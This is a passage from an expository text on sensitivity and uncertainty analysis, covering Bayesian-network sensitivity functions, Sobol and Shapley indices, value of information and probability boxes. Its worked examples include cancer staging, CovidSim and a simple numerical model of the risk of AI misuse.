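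In the rare-event example, an event becomes more likely than not when t falls below 0.0091. If the nominal value of t is 0.05, it can fall by 0.041 before this happens, but if the nominal value is 0.01, it can fall by only 0.0009. In either case, t can rise to 1 without changing which outcome is more likely.

When there are several diagnoses, the analyst calculates a curve for each one and finds where the curve of the most probable diagnosis crosses another. Van der Gaag and Renooij did this for the 932 entries of the oesophageal cancer network and its 156 patients. Before they entered any evidence, only 206 entries could affect the probabilities of the cancer's stages, but for some patients the number was higher, up to 826. Four patients, with one entry each, show that a curve's steepness is a poor guide to the ranking.

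| Patient | Nominal value of the entry | Steepness for a leading stage | Smallest change that alters the most likely stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 138 | 0.05 | 0.71 | None |
| 82 | 0.02 | 2.07 | A rise of 0.15 |
| 120 | 0.20 | 0.35 | A fall of 0.10 |
| 63 | 0.05 | 1.34 | A fall of 0.002 |

The curve for patient 82 is steep, but the stage changes only if the entry is more than eight times its nominal value. The curve for patient 120 is much flatter, yet halving the entry changes the stage. The entry for patient 63 is the probability that a CT scan wrongly shows the cancer invading the middle of the chest. No specialist could estimate it to within 0.002, and van der Gaag and Renooij point out that the different stage might lead to different treatment.

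Steepness can mislead even when the probability itself is what matters, because it can change sharply near the nominal value. For another patient, the steepness was 0.53 at the entry's nominal value of 0.07 but would have been 4.74 at 0.02. Van der Gaag and Renooij therefore recommend checking entries with a steepness above 1 and those whose nominal values are close to the bend in the curve, where the steepness is 1.

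### Deciding which numbers to refine

Sensitivity functions show which of specialists' rough guesses are worth refining. Coupé, van der Gaag and Habbema (2000), in *Sensitivity analysis: an aid for belief-network quantification*, propose varying each probability over its plausible interval, refining those with the largest effects, and then repeating the analysis, because the new values may make other probabilities important. The process stops when the network behaves well enough, when better numbers would not be worth the expense or effort of obtaining them, or when nobody knows enough to improve the numbers.

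Coupé and colleagues give plausible intervals for the brain tumour network. Applied to the patient with raised calcium and no coma, they produce these ranges:

| Entry | Nominal value | Plausible interval | Probability of a tumour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tumour, with metastatic cancer | 0.20 | 0.05 to 0.50 | 5.0% to 27.5% |
| Coma, with a tumour and raised calcium | 0.80 | 0.60 to 0.90 | 6.7% to 22.2% |
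| Tumour, without metastatic cancer | 0.05 | 0 to 0.25 | 10.0% to 22.5% |
| Coma, with raised calcium but no tumour | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 10.3% to 16.0% |
| Metastatic cancer | 0.20 | 0.10 to 0.35 | 9.6% to 15.2% |
| Raised calcium, without metastatic cancer | 0.20 | 0.15 to 0.30 | 11.0% to 13.6% |
| Raised calcium, with metastatic cancer | 0.80 | 0.75 to 0.85 | 12.3% to 12.7% |

The specialists should start with the first entry. When that entry is at the bottom of its interval, the probability of a tumour is 5.0%, just above the 4.5% at which the doctor would cancel the scan. They can leave the two calcium entries alone, at least for this patient. The entry that could raise the answer to 36% ranks only fourth because the specialists are fairly sure of its value.

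The ranking depends on the evidence, so the analyst should repeat the calculation for a range of typical patients. According to Kjærulff and van der Gaag, a 1999 study by Coupé and colleagues found high sensitivities in a medical network tested with real patient data. Even if some entries can be estimated with less effort, rough values may therefore not be enough for all of them.

### Faster calculations and joint changes

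Modern software can calculate the sensitivity to every entry in a large network within seconds. *The YODO algorithm* (Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli, 2023) uses backpropagation, the method used to train neural networks. The program calculates a probability once, then works backwards through the same steps to find its derivative with respect to every entry. Doing this for both P(h, e) and P(e) gives all the sensitivity functions. For a network with 97,851 entries, this took 0.18 seconds on an ordinary desktop computer, compared with an estimated two and a half hours for changing the entries one by one. That comparison somewhat overstates the improvement, because Kjærulff and van der Gaag's algorithm had already removed the need to change them one by one.

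Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli also applied the program to a network of disaster risk in 190 countries. They asked how likely a country with a high risk of flooding was to have a high overall risk. The answer was most sensitive to an entry of only 0.0012, the probability of a high overall risk in a country with little deprivation.

Researchers now use such methods through standard packages such as GeNIe. *Integrating Probabilistic Trees and Causal Networks for Clinical and Epidemiological Data* (2025) uses GeNIe to find the four constants, then sets each entry to 0 and to 1 to find the full range of answers. This range can exaggerate the uncertainty, since few entries could plausibly be anywhere from 0 to 1. *A Bayesian Network-Driven Zero Trust Model for Cyber Risk Quantification* (2026) uses GeNIe to make tornado charts of what stops small businesses from adopting stricter security. The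 probability of financial barriers rises from 0.603 if costs are low to 0.737 if they are high. This shows how much costs matter in the model, but not how much an error in one of its numbers would matter.

A sensitivity function for one entry leaves out errors in the others. With two uncertain entries, the numerator and denominator each need a term for the product of the two, and with n entries the formula has up to 2ⁿ⁺¹ constants. Che, Neapolitan and colleagues (1993), in *An Implementation of a Method for Computing the Uncertainty in Inferred Probabilities*, avoided the full formula by calculating only the variance in the answer due to uncertainty in all the entries. They did not calculate how much each entry contributed to this variance.

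Ballester-Ripoll and Leonelli (2024), in *Global Sensitivity Analysis of Uncertain Parameters in Bayesian Networks*, use Sobol indices to measure each uncertain entry's share of the variance in the network's answer. They illustrate the need for this with a disease that depends on two test results. Changing the probability of either positive result alone hardly affects the probability of disease, but raising both together increases it steeply. Their program treats each uncertain entry as an extra variable in the network. It averaged 13 seconds or less on each of eight networks, but it cannot handle two uncertain entries from the same distribution.

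In a network built from a survey about COVID-19, they report a correlation of only 0.51 between ranking 55 entries by steepness and ranking them by the variance each one caused alone. This figure is doubtful, because the two rankings should have been identical under the test's assumptions. The answer was a probability without evidence, so it changed linearly with each entry. They also assumed that the entries were independent, with equal variances and with their nominal values as averages. The variance an entry causes alone is then proportional to the square of its steepness. Rankings that include interactions between entries can still differ, as the example of the two tests shows. *Understanding support for AI regulation* (2025), a study of public opinion, uses both kinds of analysis, with Sobol indices to find the most informative variables and changes to single entries to check particular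 conclusions.

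## Varying all inputs together

Global methods cover the combinations of inputs that one-at-a-time analysis misses. They take many more runs of the model, and most need a probability distribution for each input. In return, the analyst learns how likely the risk is to exceed a limit, which inputs account for the uncertainty, and how much of it arises only because several inputs are uncertain together.

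### Monte Carlo propagation

The basic method is Monte Carlo propagation. The analyst draws a random value for each input from its distribution, runs the model, and repeats this thousands of times. The outputs approximate the distribution of the result, including its average, percentiles and the chance that it lies above a limit. Some recent models of AI misuse use this method.

In the running example, it is convenient to replace the share of attempts that the safeguard stops with m, the share it misses, so that R = n × p₁ × p₂ × m. Suppose that each of the four factors has its nominal value as its mean and a standard deviation of half that mean, which is a coefficient of variation of 0.5. Suppose also that the factors are independent and lognormal, meaning that their logarithms follow a bell curve. Each then has a 95% chance of lying between 0.35 and 2.3 times its nominal value, which is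 roughly as wide as the ranges the organisation considers plausible. (A lognormal probability can exceed 1, but for the first step this happens only about once in 7,000 draws.)

A product of independent lognormal factors is also lognormal, so the results here can be calculated exactly, without simulation. The mean risk is 0.05 events a year, as before. The median is lower, at 0.032, because a few very high values pull up the mean, and 90% of the distribution lies between 0.007 and 0.15. Although the mean is half the organisation's limit of 0.1, there is an 11% probability that the true risk exceeds the limit.

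A simulation would give nearly the same answer. With 1,000 runs, the estimate of that 11% has a standard error of one percentage point, and halving the error takes four times as many runs. The error does not depend on how many inputs the model has, which is the main advantage of random sampling over trying every combination on a grid.

Rare events are much harder to estimate. *High-dimensional reliability-oriented Shapley effects estimation* (Monteiro, Morio and colleagues, 2026) gives the rule of thumb that estimating a probability of about 10⁻ʳ to within 10% takes 10ʳ⁺² runs. A probability of one in a billion would take 100 billion runs. Engineers therefore use methods such as importance sampling, which draws dangerous combinations of inputs more often than they occur and then gives each one less weight to compensate.

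### Morris screening

Monte Carlo propagation measures the uncertainty in the output but does not divide it among the inputs. If a model is slow or has dozens of inputs, it makes sense to first find the inputs that hardly affect the output. Morris screening does this with relatively few model runs. It still changes one input at a time, but from many starting points.

The analyst rescales every input to the range 0 to 1, picks a random starting point on a grid, and changes the inputs one at a time by a fixed step Δ, keeping each change when making the next. Changing each of k inputs once takes k + 1 runs. Each change gives an elementary effect, which is the change in the output divided by Δ. Repeating the procedure from r starting points takes r(k + 1) runs and gives r elementary effects for each input.

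A large average effect means the input matters. A large spread means its effect depends on the values of the other inputs or the output responds to it nonlinearly, and the method cannot distinguish the two. Positive and negative effects can cancel in the average, so a later version of the method averages their absolute values.

In the running example, the elementary effect of the number of attempts is 80 × p₁ × p₂ × m, because its range is 80 attempts wide. This effect is 0.004 when the other inputs are at their best values and 0.64 when they are at their worst. If every value in the ranges is equally likely, the average is about 0.14, compared with 0.17 for the safeguard and 0.12 for each step. The order is the same as in the tornado chart, but the chart doesn't show that the effect of the number of attempts can vary 160-fold depending on the other inputs.

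Francom and Nachtsheim tried the method on a model of how strongly a metal resists deformation, which has ten uncertain inputs. With only 44 runs, the method identified inputs 6, 3 and 7 as the ones to look at, and showed that the effect of input 6 varied. An analysis that took far more computation gave consistent results, attributing about 70% of the variance in the output to input 6 alone, 10% to input 3 and 5% to input 7, with another 9% from the interactions of input 6 with the other two.

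### First-order and total indices

Those percentages are Sobol indices, named after the mathematician Ilya Sobol'. They divide the variance of the output among the inputs and their interactions. For an output Y and an input Xᵢ, the first-order index is

Sᵢ = V[E(Y | Xᵢ)] / V(Y),

where E is an average and V a variance. To see what this means, imagine plotting the outputs of a Monte Carlo run against one input, cutting the plot into narrow vertical strips, and marking the average output in each strip. If the marks rise and fall a lot, the input has a high first-order index. The index is also the fraction by which the variance would fall, on average, if somebody found out the true value of that input.

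The total index adds every interaction in which the input takes part:

Tᵢ = E[V(Y | all inputs except Xᵢ)] / V(Y).

Lo Piano, Ferretti and colleagues (2022) describe an input's total-effect index in *Variance-based sensitivity analysis* as the fraction of the output variance that would remain, on average, if we knew all the other inputs perfectly.

For the running example, both indices follow from a short calculation. Measure every variance in units of the squared mean, so that each factor has a variance of 0.5² = 0.25. For a product of independent factors, the quantities "1 + variance" multiply, so the variance of the risk is

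1.25⁴ − 1 = 1.441.

If the organisation learns the true number of attempts, its expected risk becomes proportional to that number and so has a variance of 0.25. The first-order index is therefore 0.25 / 1.441 = 0.17. If it instead learns the other three factors, the remaining variance averages 0.25 × 1.25³ = 0.488, so the total index is 0.488 / 1.441 = 0.34. Each of the other three factors has the same two indices. The calculation uses only the means and coefficients of variation, so the factors need not be lognormal.

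The four first-order indices add up to 0.69. The remaining 31% of the variance comes from interactions, with 26 percentage points from pairs of factors and nearly all the rest from groups of three. The total indices add up to 1.36 because each interaction counts once for every factor in it, much as Fussell-Vesely values can add up to more than 1.

Even a good study of one factor would leave most of the uncertainty about the risk. The standard deviation of the risk is 0.060, which is larger than the mean. Knowing any one factor perfectly would remove 17% of the variance, but would reduce the typical standard deviation only to 0.055.

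The two indices suit different purposes. Analysts use the first-order index to decide which input to measure first and the total index to decide which inputs they can safely fix at their nominal values. Puy, Lo Piano and colleagues (2021), in *sensobol*, use a standard test function to show why a low first-order index is not enough for the second purpose:

Y = sin(x₁) + 2 sin²(x₂) + x₃⁴ sin(x₁),

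with every input between −π and π. The third input only magnifies sin(x₁), which is negative as often as it is positive, so the average output is the same whatever the value of x₃. Its first-order index is exactly 0, yet its total index is 0.62. Somebody who fixed it at 0 would lose most of the variance.

A model with k inputs has 2ᵏ − 1 indices, one for every possible group of inputs. That is 15 for the running example and 1,023 for a model with ten inputs. Most analysts therefore calculate only the first-order and total index of each input. If the two are equal, the input acts on its own. If the total index is larger, the input interacts with at least one other input, but the two indices do not show which.

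### Two matrices and N(k + 2) runs

Real models seldom allow a calculation by hand. Following the definitions literally would need a simulation inside a simulation, with thousands of runs for each of thousands of fixed values. The standard design avoids this by reusing the same numbers:

1. Draw two independent tables of random inputs, A and B. Each has N rows, one per run, and k columns, one per input.
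2. For each input i, make a further table Aᵢ by copying A and replacing column i with column i of B.
3. Run the model on every row of A, of B and of the k mixed tables. This takes N(k + 2) runs.

Each row of A now differs from the matching row of Aᵢ in one input only, while each row of B shares only that input with the matching row of Aᵢ. Writing f for the model's output, Σ for the sum over all N rows and V for the variance of the output, the usual estimators are

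Sᵢ ≈ (1/N) Σ f(B) × [f(Aᵢ) − f(A)] / V

Tᵢ ≈ (1/2N) Σ [f(A) − f(Aᵢ)]² / V.

The first comes from a 2010 paper by Saltelli and colleagues. It works because the outputs for B and Aᵢ can rise and fall together only through the one input they share. The second is named after Michiel Jansen, who published it in 1999, although Lo Piano and colleagues trace it to a 1982 Russian paper. It works because half the average squared difference between two independent draws equals their variance.

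Suppose one row of A has 60 attempts, step probabilities of 0.15 and 0.12, and a miss rate of 4%, which gives a risk of 0.0432. If the same row of B has 40 attempts, the mixed row gives a risk of 0.0288. Half the squared difference is 0.0001. The average of these terms over many rows approaches 0.00122. Dividing that average by the variance of the risk, 0.0036, gives the total index of 0.34.

In *A comprehensive comparison of total-order estimators for global sensitivity analysis* (2020), Puy, Becker and colleagues tested eight formulas for the total index. The results of earlier comparisons had depended on the choice of test function and sample size, so Puy and colleagues varied these and other settings at random. Jansen's formula was among the most accurate for both ranking inputs and estimating the indices. *A stochastic dose-response framework for environmentally persistent pathogens*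 (2026) uses this formula together with Jansen's formula for the first-order index.

The number of runs grows quickly. In one example from the *sensobol* paper, Puy and colleagues used 1,024 rows for eight inputs, which took 10,240 runs. The leading input had an estimated first-order index of 0.72, but its 95% confidence interval ran from 0.58 to 0.85. To measure numerical error, they also calculated indices for a dummy input that the model does not use. The third input's total index, 0.035, was too small to distinguish from that error.

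If each run takes hours, analysts often fit an emulator, a fast statistical approximation to the model, and calculate the indices from it. For the metal model, Francom and Nachtsheim found that an emulator built from 1,000 runs gave the same first-order and total indices as a direct method that used two million. The emulator outperformed the direct methods until they had tens of thousands of runs.

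### Interactions depend on the scale

The 31% share of interactions in the running example disappears if the organisation analyses the logarithm of the risk instead. The logarithm turns the product into a sum of four terms, and the variance of a sum of independent terms is the sum of their variances. With four equally uncertain lognormal factors, each factor's first-order and total indices are both 0.25.

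Neither analysis is wrong. Interactions in this sense depend on both the model and the scale used to measure its output, so a report that "31% of the uncertainty comes from interactions" means little without the scale. The original scale measures how many more or fewer harmful events there might be, while the logarithmic scale measures the factor by which the estimate might be wrong.

The choice of scale can change which input matters most. Suppose the step probabilities are known, and attempts are equally likely to number 50 or 150 a year. There is a 90% chance that the safeguard misses 5% of attempts and a 10% chance that it misses only 0.05%. On the logarithmic scale, the safeguard accounts for 86% of the variance, because the hundredfold difference between its possible miss rates is so large, even though the lower rate is unlikely. On the original scale, attempts account for 65% and the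 safeguard for 28%. The original scale is the better guide here because the organisation has a limit of 0.1. If the safeguard misses 5% of attempts, the risk is 0.05 with 50 attempts and 0.15 with 150, so the number of attempts determines whether the organisation is over its limit. The logarithmic scale gives a threefold difference between two risks far below the limit as much weight as a threefold difference that crosses it.

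### Heavy tails

Variance averages squared distances from the mean, so a few extreme outputs can dominate it. This makes the indices hard to estimate. *Scalable extensions to given-data Sobol' index estimators* (2025) notes that a handful of runs may produce most of the variance in a small sample. Even with unlimited runs, the variance may not match what the analyst means by uncertainty.

Several other measures compare the whole distribution of the output before and after somebody fixes an input:

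- The delta index is half the area between the two probability curves, averaged over the values at which the input might be fixed.
- The PAWN index uses cumulative curves, which give the probability that the output is below each value. It takes the largest vertical gap between the two curves, and the analyst then averages this gap or takes its median or maximum.
- Mutual information is the average fall in entropy, which measures how spread out a distribution is without regard to how far apart its values lie.

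Chen and Li (2024), in *Comparison of global sensitivity analysis methods for a fire spread model*, found a case where these measures disagree. Their model predicts how fast a fire moves through Australian eucalypt forest. In winds up to 5 km/h, the fire's speed depends only on humidity and temperature. Above 5 km/h, it also depends on wind and the age of the fuel, and can be much higher. They set the average wind at 4.7 km/h with a standard deviation of 0.5, so it exceeds the threshold about 27% of the time.

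| Input | Sobol total index | Delta index | Mutual information | PAWN index |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wind speed | 0.92 | 0.35 | 0.61 | 0.50 |
| Humidity | 0.10 | 0.19 | 0.80 | 0.61 |
| Fuel age | 0.02 | 0.10 | 0.01 | 0.08 |
| Temperature | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.21 |

Wind is nine times as important as humidity by Sobol index, but humidity ranks first by mutual information and PAWN. Fixing the wind at 4.7 km/h removes all the fast fires, which cuts the variance from 246 to 20. Fixing the humidity doesn't remove the fast fires, but it narrows the range of speeds in ordinary conditions, which make up most of the distribution.

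Chen and Li advise against relying on variance in cases like this. Their advice is reasonable for predicting a typical fire, but evacuation planners need to know about fast fires, and the wind determines whether one occurs. Variance is sensitive to extreme outputs, which is sometimes an advantage in safety work.

The two kinds of measure also disagree outside forest-fire models. *Derivative based global sensitivity analysis and its entropic link* (Yang, 2023) discusses a ratio of two skewed inputs that have equal total indices, although fixing the numerator changes the output's distribution more than fixing the denominator. *Neighbourhood flood damage amplifies mortgage default cascades* (Valle, Kandhai and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulation of Dutch mortgages after floods, in which both kinds of measure ranked the same input first. But the input that governs how strongly debt discourages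 households from paying had the second-highest Sobol index and no detectable effect when measured by PAWN.

An advantage of distribution-based measures is that the analyst does not have to choose a scale for the output. Francom and Nachtsheim point out that taking the logarithm of the output leaves the delta index unchanged. The measures are harder to interpret, though, because a delta of 0.35 is not a share of any quantity. *A sensitivity analysis of the PAWN sensitivity index* (2019) varied the settings that the analyst has to choose for the PAWN index and showed that the index depends on them.

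### Whether the risk exceeds a limit

An organisation with a risk limit may not care how far the risk varies below it. The analyst can then replace the output with a variable that is 1 if the risk exceeds the limit and 0 otherwise, and calculate Sobol indices for that variable. Monteiro and colleagues call these target indices. The variance to be divided up is q(1 − q), where q is the probability of exceeding the limit.

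For the running example with lognormal factors, the three possible outputs give very different pictures.

| Output | First-order index of each factor | Total index of each factor | Share of variance from interactions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk | 0.17 | 0.34 | 31% |
| Logarithm of the risk | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0% |
| Whether the risk exceeds 0.1 | 0.11 | 0.53 | 56% |

More than half of the uncertainty about whether the organisation is over its limit comes from interactions between the four factors, because it usually takes two or more bad values to exceed the limit. Learning one factor alone therefore resolves little of the uncertainty, but if the organisation already knows the other three, the fourth often determines whether it is over the limit.

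Target indices take many model runs to estimate if the event is rare, since nearly all the runs return 0. Monteiro and colleagues review methods that need only a sample of failures. These methods compare an input's distribution among the failures with its overall distribution. If the two are the same, the input has no first-order effect on whether the failure occurs. A related approach, conditional sensitivity analysis, considers only the failure region and measures which inputs determine how bad a failure is. *On quantile oriented sensitivity analysis* (2021) develops indices for a chosen percentile of the output, such as the 95th.

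### Dependent inputs and Shapley effects

All these calculations assume that the inputs are independent. In practice, errors in different inputs are often correlated. For example, if the organisation's experts have underestimated attackers' skill, both step probabilities are probably too low.

When inputs are correlated, their Sobol indices can no longer be read as shares of the output's variance. Suppose the output is the sum of two inputs, each with a variance of 1, and their correlation is 0.8. Learning either input reveals a great deal about the other, so each has a first-order index of 0.9, and the two add up to 1.8. Once one input is known, little uncertainty remains about the other, so each has a total index of only 0.1, which is smaller than its first-order index. The correlation also raises the output's variance from 2 to 3.6, so an analyst who wrongly assumes independence will understate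 the uncertainty as well as misattribute it.

Shapley effects are never negative and always add up to 1. They are based on the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings fairly among its players, and they divide the variance among the inputs in the same way. The analyst imagines learning the inputs one at a time, records how much more of the variance each one explains, and averages over all possible orders. In the example, an input explains 0.9 of the variance if it comes first and the remaining 0.1 if it comes second, so each has a Shapley effect of 0.5. When the inputs are independent, each input's Shapley effect lies between its first-order and total indices. In the running example, each factor's effect is 0.25.

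Monteiro and colleagues point out that a Shapley effect does not show whether an input matters because it interacts with other inputs or because it is correlated with them, and that an input can have a positive effect even if the model does not use it. Suppose the output equals the first input, the second input has a correlation of 0.8 with the first, and both are normally distributed. The second input explains 0.64 of the output's variance if it is considered before the first and none if it is considered after, so its Shapley effect is the average, 0.32. This is useful for deciding what to measure, since measuring the second input would help to predict the output. But it would mislead an engineer who wants to reduce the output, because changing the second input would not affect it.

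Each extra input doubles the number of groups to evaluate. Monteiro and colleagues say that existing methods for target Shapley effects typically handle fewer than ten inputs, and their own method is for larger models. *Developments and applications of Shapley effects to reliability-oriented sensitivity analysis* applies these effects to a threshold in a 2021 study of a COVID-19 model.

### CovidSim

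CovidSim, a much larger epidemic model from Imperial College London, simulates the spread of COVID-19 among individual people at home, school, university and work. The British government partly relied on it in March and April 2020. Edeling, Arabnejad and colleagues (2021), in *The Impact of Uncertainty on Predictions of the CovidSim Epidemiological Code*, counted 940 inputs, far too many to vary together in a global analysis.

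With help from the model's developers, the researchers chose 60 inputs to explore. Many of the others, such as those for vaccination, had no role in the simulations. The researchers narrowed the 60 to 19 in three exploratory rounds and gave each of the 19 a uniform distribution over a range based on data or expert opinion. The claim that the output is most sensitive to 19 of the 940 inputs rests partly on judgement, because nobody varied the 880 inputs left out at the start.

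They then ran the model 3,000 times for each of two sets of policies. With 19 inputs, the two-matrix design would have allowed only about 140 rows, so they used an adaptive method. It fits a polynomial to the outputs, keeps adding runs along the inputs that seem to matter, and calculates the Sobol indices from the polynomial.

| | Stricter policies | Looser policies |
|---|---|---|
| New intensive care cases a week that trigger closures and distancing | 60 | 400 |
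| Average number of people each case infects without controls | 2.4 | 2.6 |
| Variance explained by the three leading inputs alone | about 50% | about 67% |
| Variance explained by all 19 inputs acting alone | just under 80% | about 90% |
| Relative uncertainty of the output, as a multiple of that of the inputs | 3.13 | 1.99 |

The three most influential inputs were the effectiveness of social distancing, the delay before infected people began to isolate, and the time between catching the virus and becoming infectious. The last mattered most only briefly, at the start of the epidemic.

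Under the stricter policies, Imperial's original report had predicted 8,700 deaths over 800 days. The mean of the new distribution was almost twice the current version's prediction of 9,500, and its tail reached five or six times the original report's prediction. Under the looser policies, a single run with the standard inputs took about 600 days to reach 50,000 deaths, but runs with other plausible inputs could reach that total in under 200 days.

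The best-known finding is that the model magnifies uncertainty by "up to 300%". This is the 3.13 in the table, the ratio of the output's coefficient of variation, averaged over time, to the inputs' average of 0.195. A ratio of 3 means that the output was much less certain than a typical input, but it doesn't show that the program is unstable, because simple products can have similar or larger ratios. The running example multiplies only four numbers, and its ratio is 1.20 / 0.5 = 2.4. A product of 19 independent inputs, each as uncertain as CovidSim's were on average, would have a ratio of 5.2.

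The distributions, though wide, also failed to cover the deaths Britain recorded. Edeling and colleagues concluded that uncertainty about the model's structure and the scenario mattered too, and their ranges for the 19 inputs included neither.

### What it is worth to learn an input

An input may account for most of the variance in the output without affecting the decision. The value of information measures the decision's sensitivity. It is the expected payoff if the decision-maker can learn something before choosing, minus the expected payoff of the best choice without that information.

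Suppose that deploying a system pays 1.2 − 10R, say in millions of dollars, and that waiting pays 0. Deploying is better if the risk R is below 0.12. If R is equally likely to be 0.02 or 0.18, its mean is 0.10, so deploying has an expected payoff of 0.2, and an organisation that learns nothing more should deploy. If it could learn R first, it would deploy at 0.02 for a payoff of 1.0 and wait at 0.18 for a payoff of 0. The average payoff would then be 0.5, so learning R is worth 0.5 − 0.2 = 0.3.

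If R is instead 0.09 or 0.11, the payoff from deploying is 0.3 or 0.1 respectively. The organisation should deploy in either case, so learning R has no value, even though R accounts for all the variance in the payoff.

The size of the uncertainty does not settle the matter. The table adds two further cases, again with equal chances.

| Possible values of R | Standard deviation of R | Best choice now | Value of learning R |
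|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 or 0.18 | 0.08 | Deploy | 0.3 |
| 0.02 or 0.10 | 0.04 | Deploy | 0 |
| 0.09 or 0.11 | 0.01 | Deploy | 0 |
| 0.11 or 0.13 | 0.01 | Either | 0.05 |

R is four times as uncertain in the second case as in the fourth, but learning its true value could change the decision only in the fourth. Learning an input's true value is useful only if that value might lie beyond the switching value.

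The same method gives the value of learning a single input. For each value the input might have, the analyst averages each action's payoff over the remaining inputs and picks the action with the highest average. The value of learning the input is the average of these highest payoffs minus the best average payoff available without the information. The analyst can group existing Monte Carlo runs by the input's value to estimate this.

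With the four lognormal factors of the running example, deploying has an expected payoff of 1.2 − 10 × 0.05 = 0.7. Learning one factor would change the decision only if that factor turned out to be more than 2.4 times its nominal value, which happens about 2% of the time. Learning one factor is therefore worth 0.0045, less than 1% of the expected payoff. Learning all four is worth 0.065, about 15 times as much.

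These values are upper limits, because they assume that a study reveals the input exactly. A study of the safeguard alone would not be worth buying at 0.01 in the same units, however high the safeguard's Sobol index. A study of all four factors could be worth buying at 0.04 if it were accurate enough, even though a study of any one factor would not be worth 0.01.

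## Inputs without an agreed probability distribution

Monte Carlo runs and Sobol indices need a probability distribution for each input, and often nobody has good grounds for choosing one. In the running example, the organisation has only a range for each input. If it treats every value in each range as equally likely, the mean risk is 0.103 harmful events a year, just over its limit of 0.1. If it instead treats every value of each input's logarithm as equally likely, a common choice when estimates may be wrong by a large factor, the mean is 0.045. Whether the system keeps running therefore depends on which distribution the organisation chooses, even though the ranges are the same.

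Several methods avoid this choice. They work with ranges of values or with whole sets of distributions, and report the highest and lowest results.

### Convenient priors

A distribution chosen for convenience distorts the results most when there are few data to correct it. Suppose engineers test a protection system on 1,000 independent demands, which are occasions when it has to act. They start with a prior distribution for the probability of failure on demand and update it with Bayes' theorem. The table compares three standard priors, including the Jeffreys prior, which gives extra weight to values near 0 and 1.

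| Prior | Expected failure probability after no failures | After 20 failures |
|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.0010 | 0.0210 |
| Jeffreys | 0.0005 | 0.0205 |
| Uniform in the logarithm, from one in a billion to 1 | 0.000075 | 0.0200 |

The three answers are within 5% of each other when there are 20 failures, but differ by a factor of 13 when there are none, as is usual for safety-critical systems. Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, point out that people who force themselves to state a complete distribution add assumptions they cannot justify, and that these assumptions can dominate the conclusion when failures are rare or absent. *A Safety Framework for Critical Systems Utilising Deep Neural Networks* (2020) warns that the uniform and Jeffreys priors can make such a conclusion dangerously optimistic.

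### Intervals and pinching

Interval analysis uses only the lowest and highest value of each input. In the running example, these give the full range of 0.001 to 0.8 events a year. If the four input ranges are right, the true risk must lie within that range, whatever the inputs' distributions and whether or not the inputs are correlated.

The bounds can be wider than necessary if an uncertain input appears more than once in a formula. Suppose between 40% and 60% of attackers are novices, so between 40% and 60% are not. Adding the two intervals gives a total of 80% to 120%, although the true total is always 100%. A program that works through a long formula step by step can make this mistake repeatedly, though its bounds will still contain the true answer.

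To find out which input is responsible for the width, the analyst can replace one uncertain input with a more precise one and recalculate. Ferson and Tucker call this pinching. They measure its effect as

percentage reduction = 100 × (1 − uncertainty after pinching / uncertainty before).

Fixing the safeguard at 95% narrows the risk to between 0.005 and 0.4, an interval 51% narrower than the original. Fixing any of the other three inputs at its nominal value reduces the width by about 50%. The four reductions add up to about 200%, so they are not shares of a total. Ferson and Tucker call it the "anova myth" to believe that every measure of uncertainty divides up neatly, as variance does.

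The result also depends on the value the analyst chooses. If the safeguard stopped only 90% of attempts, the interval would be 0.01 to 0.8, hardly narrower than before. If it stopped 99%, the interval would be 0.001 to 0.08, entirely below the limit. Any safeguard that stops more than 98.75% would keep the risk below 0.1 even with the other inputs at their worst. This threshold is a more useful target for engineers than the switching value of 90%, which assumes that the other three estimates are correct.

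### Probability boxes

An interval leaves out anything people know about how an input varies. Engineers may know, for example, what kind of distribution wave heights follow without knowing its exact parameters. A probability box, or p-box, can express such partial knowledge. Its two cumulative curves give the lowest and highest probability that the quantity is below each value. The p-box represents every distribution whose cumulative curve fits between them.

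*Uncertainty propagation of p-boxes using sparse polynomial chaos expansions* (2016) distinguishes parametric p-boxes, in which the distribution's shape is known and its parameters are given as intervals, from free p-boxes, in which the distribution can have any shape. As data accumulate, the p-box's two bounding curves move closer together until they become a single distribution, as *Probability bound analysis* (2020) describes.

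Suppose the organisation trusts only that its risk lies between 0.001 and 0.8 and has a mean of 0.05. The probability that the risk is at least 0.1 could then be anywhere from zero, if the risk is certain to be 0.05, to just under 50%, if the risk is either 0.001 or 0.1. The 11% that came from lognormal factors is within this range, but it depends on the lognormal shape.

To combine two independent p-boxes, a program cuts each one into, say, 100 horizontal slices, each an interval with a probability of 0.01. The program applies interval arithmetic to all 10,000 pairs of slices, gives each result a probability of 0.0001, and assembles the results into a new p-box. This method requires a formula that the program can follow step by step. If the analyst can only run a large simulation and look at its output, sampling gives approximate bounds without a guarantee.

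Ferson and Tucker demonstrate the method on a sea dike with a protective facing of blocks. A formula subtracts the stress of the waves from the strength of the facing, and the dike is unreliable if the result is negative. Ferson and Tucker have only intervals for the density and thickness of the blocks, the slope of the facing, and a "model factor" that represents uncertainty about the formula itself. They assume distribution shapes for the height and steepness of the waves, which vary with the weather, and give intervals for the parameters.

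| Method | Probability of a negative result |
|---|---|
| Ordinary Monte Carlo, with uniform distributions in place of the intervals | 0.000014 |
| Monte Carlo in two loops, which separates ignorance from natural variation | 0.00015 on average, 0.008 at most |
| P-boxes, with independent inputs | 0 to 0.044 |
| P-boxes, with no assumption about dependence | 0 to 0.24 |

The upper bound of 0.044 is about 3,100 times the ordinary Monte Carlo figure. (Ferson and Tucker print "over 3,600", which does not match their numbers.) Eight uncertain quantities must all be at the bad ends of their ranges to reach this bound. The two-loop simulation drew 10,000 random combinations of these quantities and produced nothing worse than 0.008, because uniform, independent draws rarely put all eight near their worst values.

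Ferson and Tucker argue that such a combination is entirely plausible, since the ranges express ignorance and no evidence rules it out. That doesn't make it likely, but the engineers should know that the reassuring figure of 0.000014 relies on distributions that nobody had evidence for.

They then pinched one input at a time and measured the output's uncertainty as the area between its two curves. They replaced each of the four intervals with its midpoint, and each of the two wave inputs with a precise distribution, which removes the ignorance about that input but keeps its natural variation.

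| Input | Reduction in uncertainty | Range over all possible pinchings |
|---|---|---|
| Model factor | 53% | 41% to 60% |
| Wave height | 23% | 15% to 30% |
| Block thickness | 10% | 9.2% to 11% |
| Slope | 6.5% | 3.8% to 9.1% |
| Block density | 5.5% | 4.7% to 5.7% |
| Wave steepness | 3.6% | 2.0% to 5.2% |

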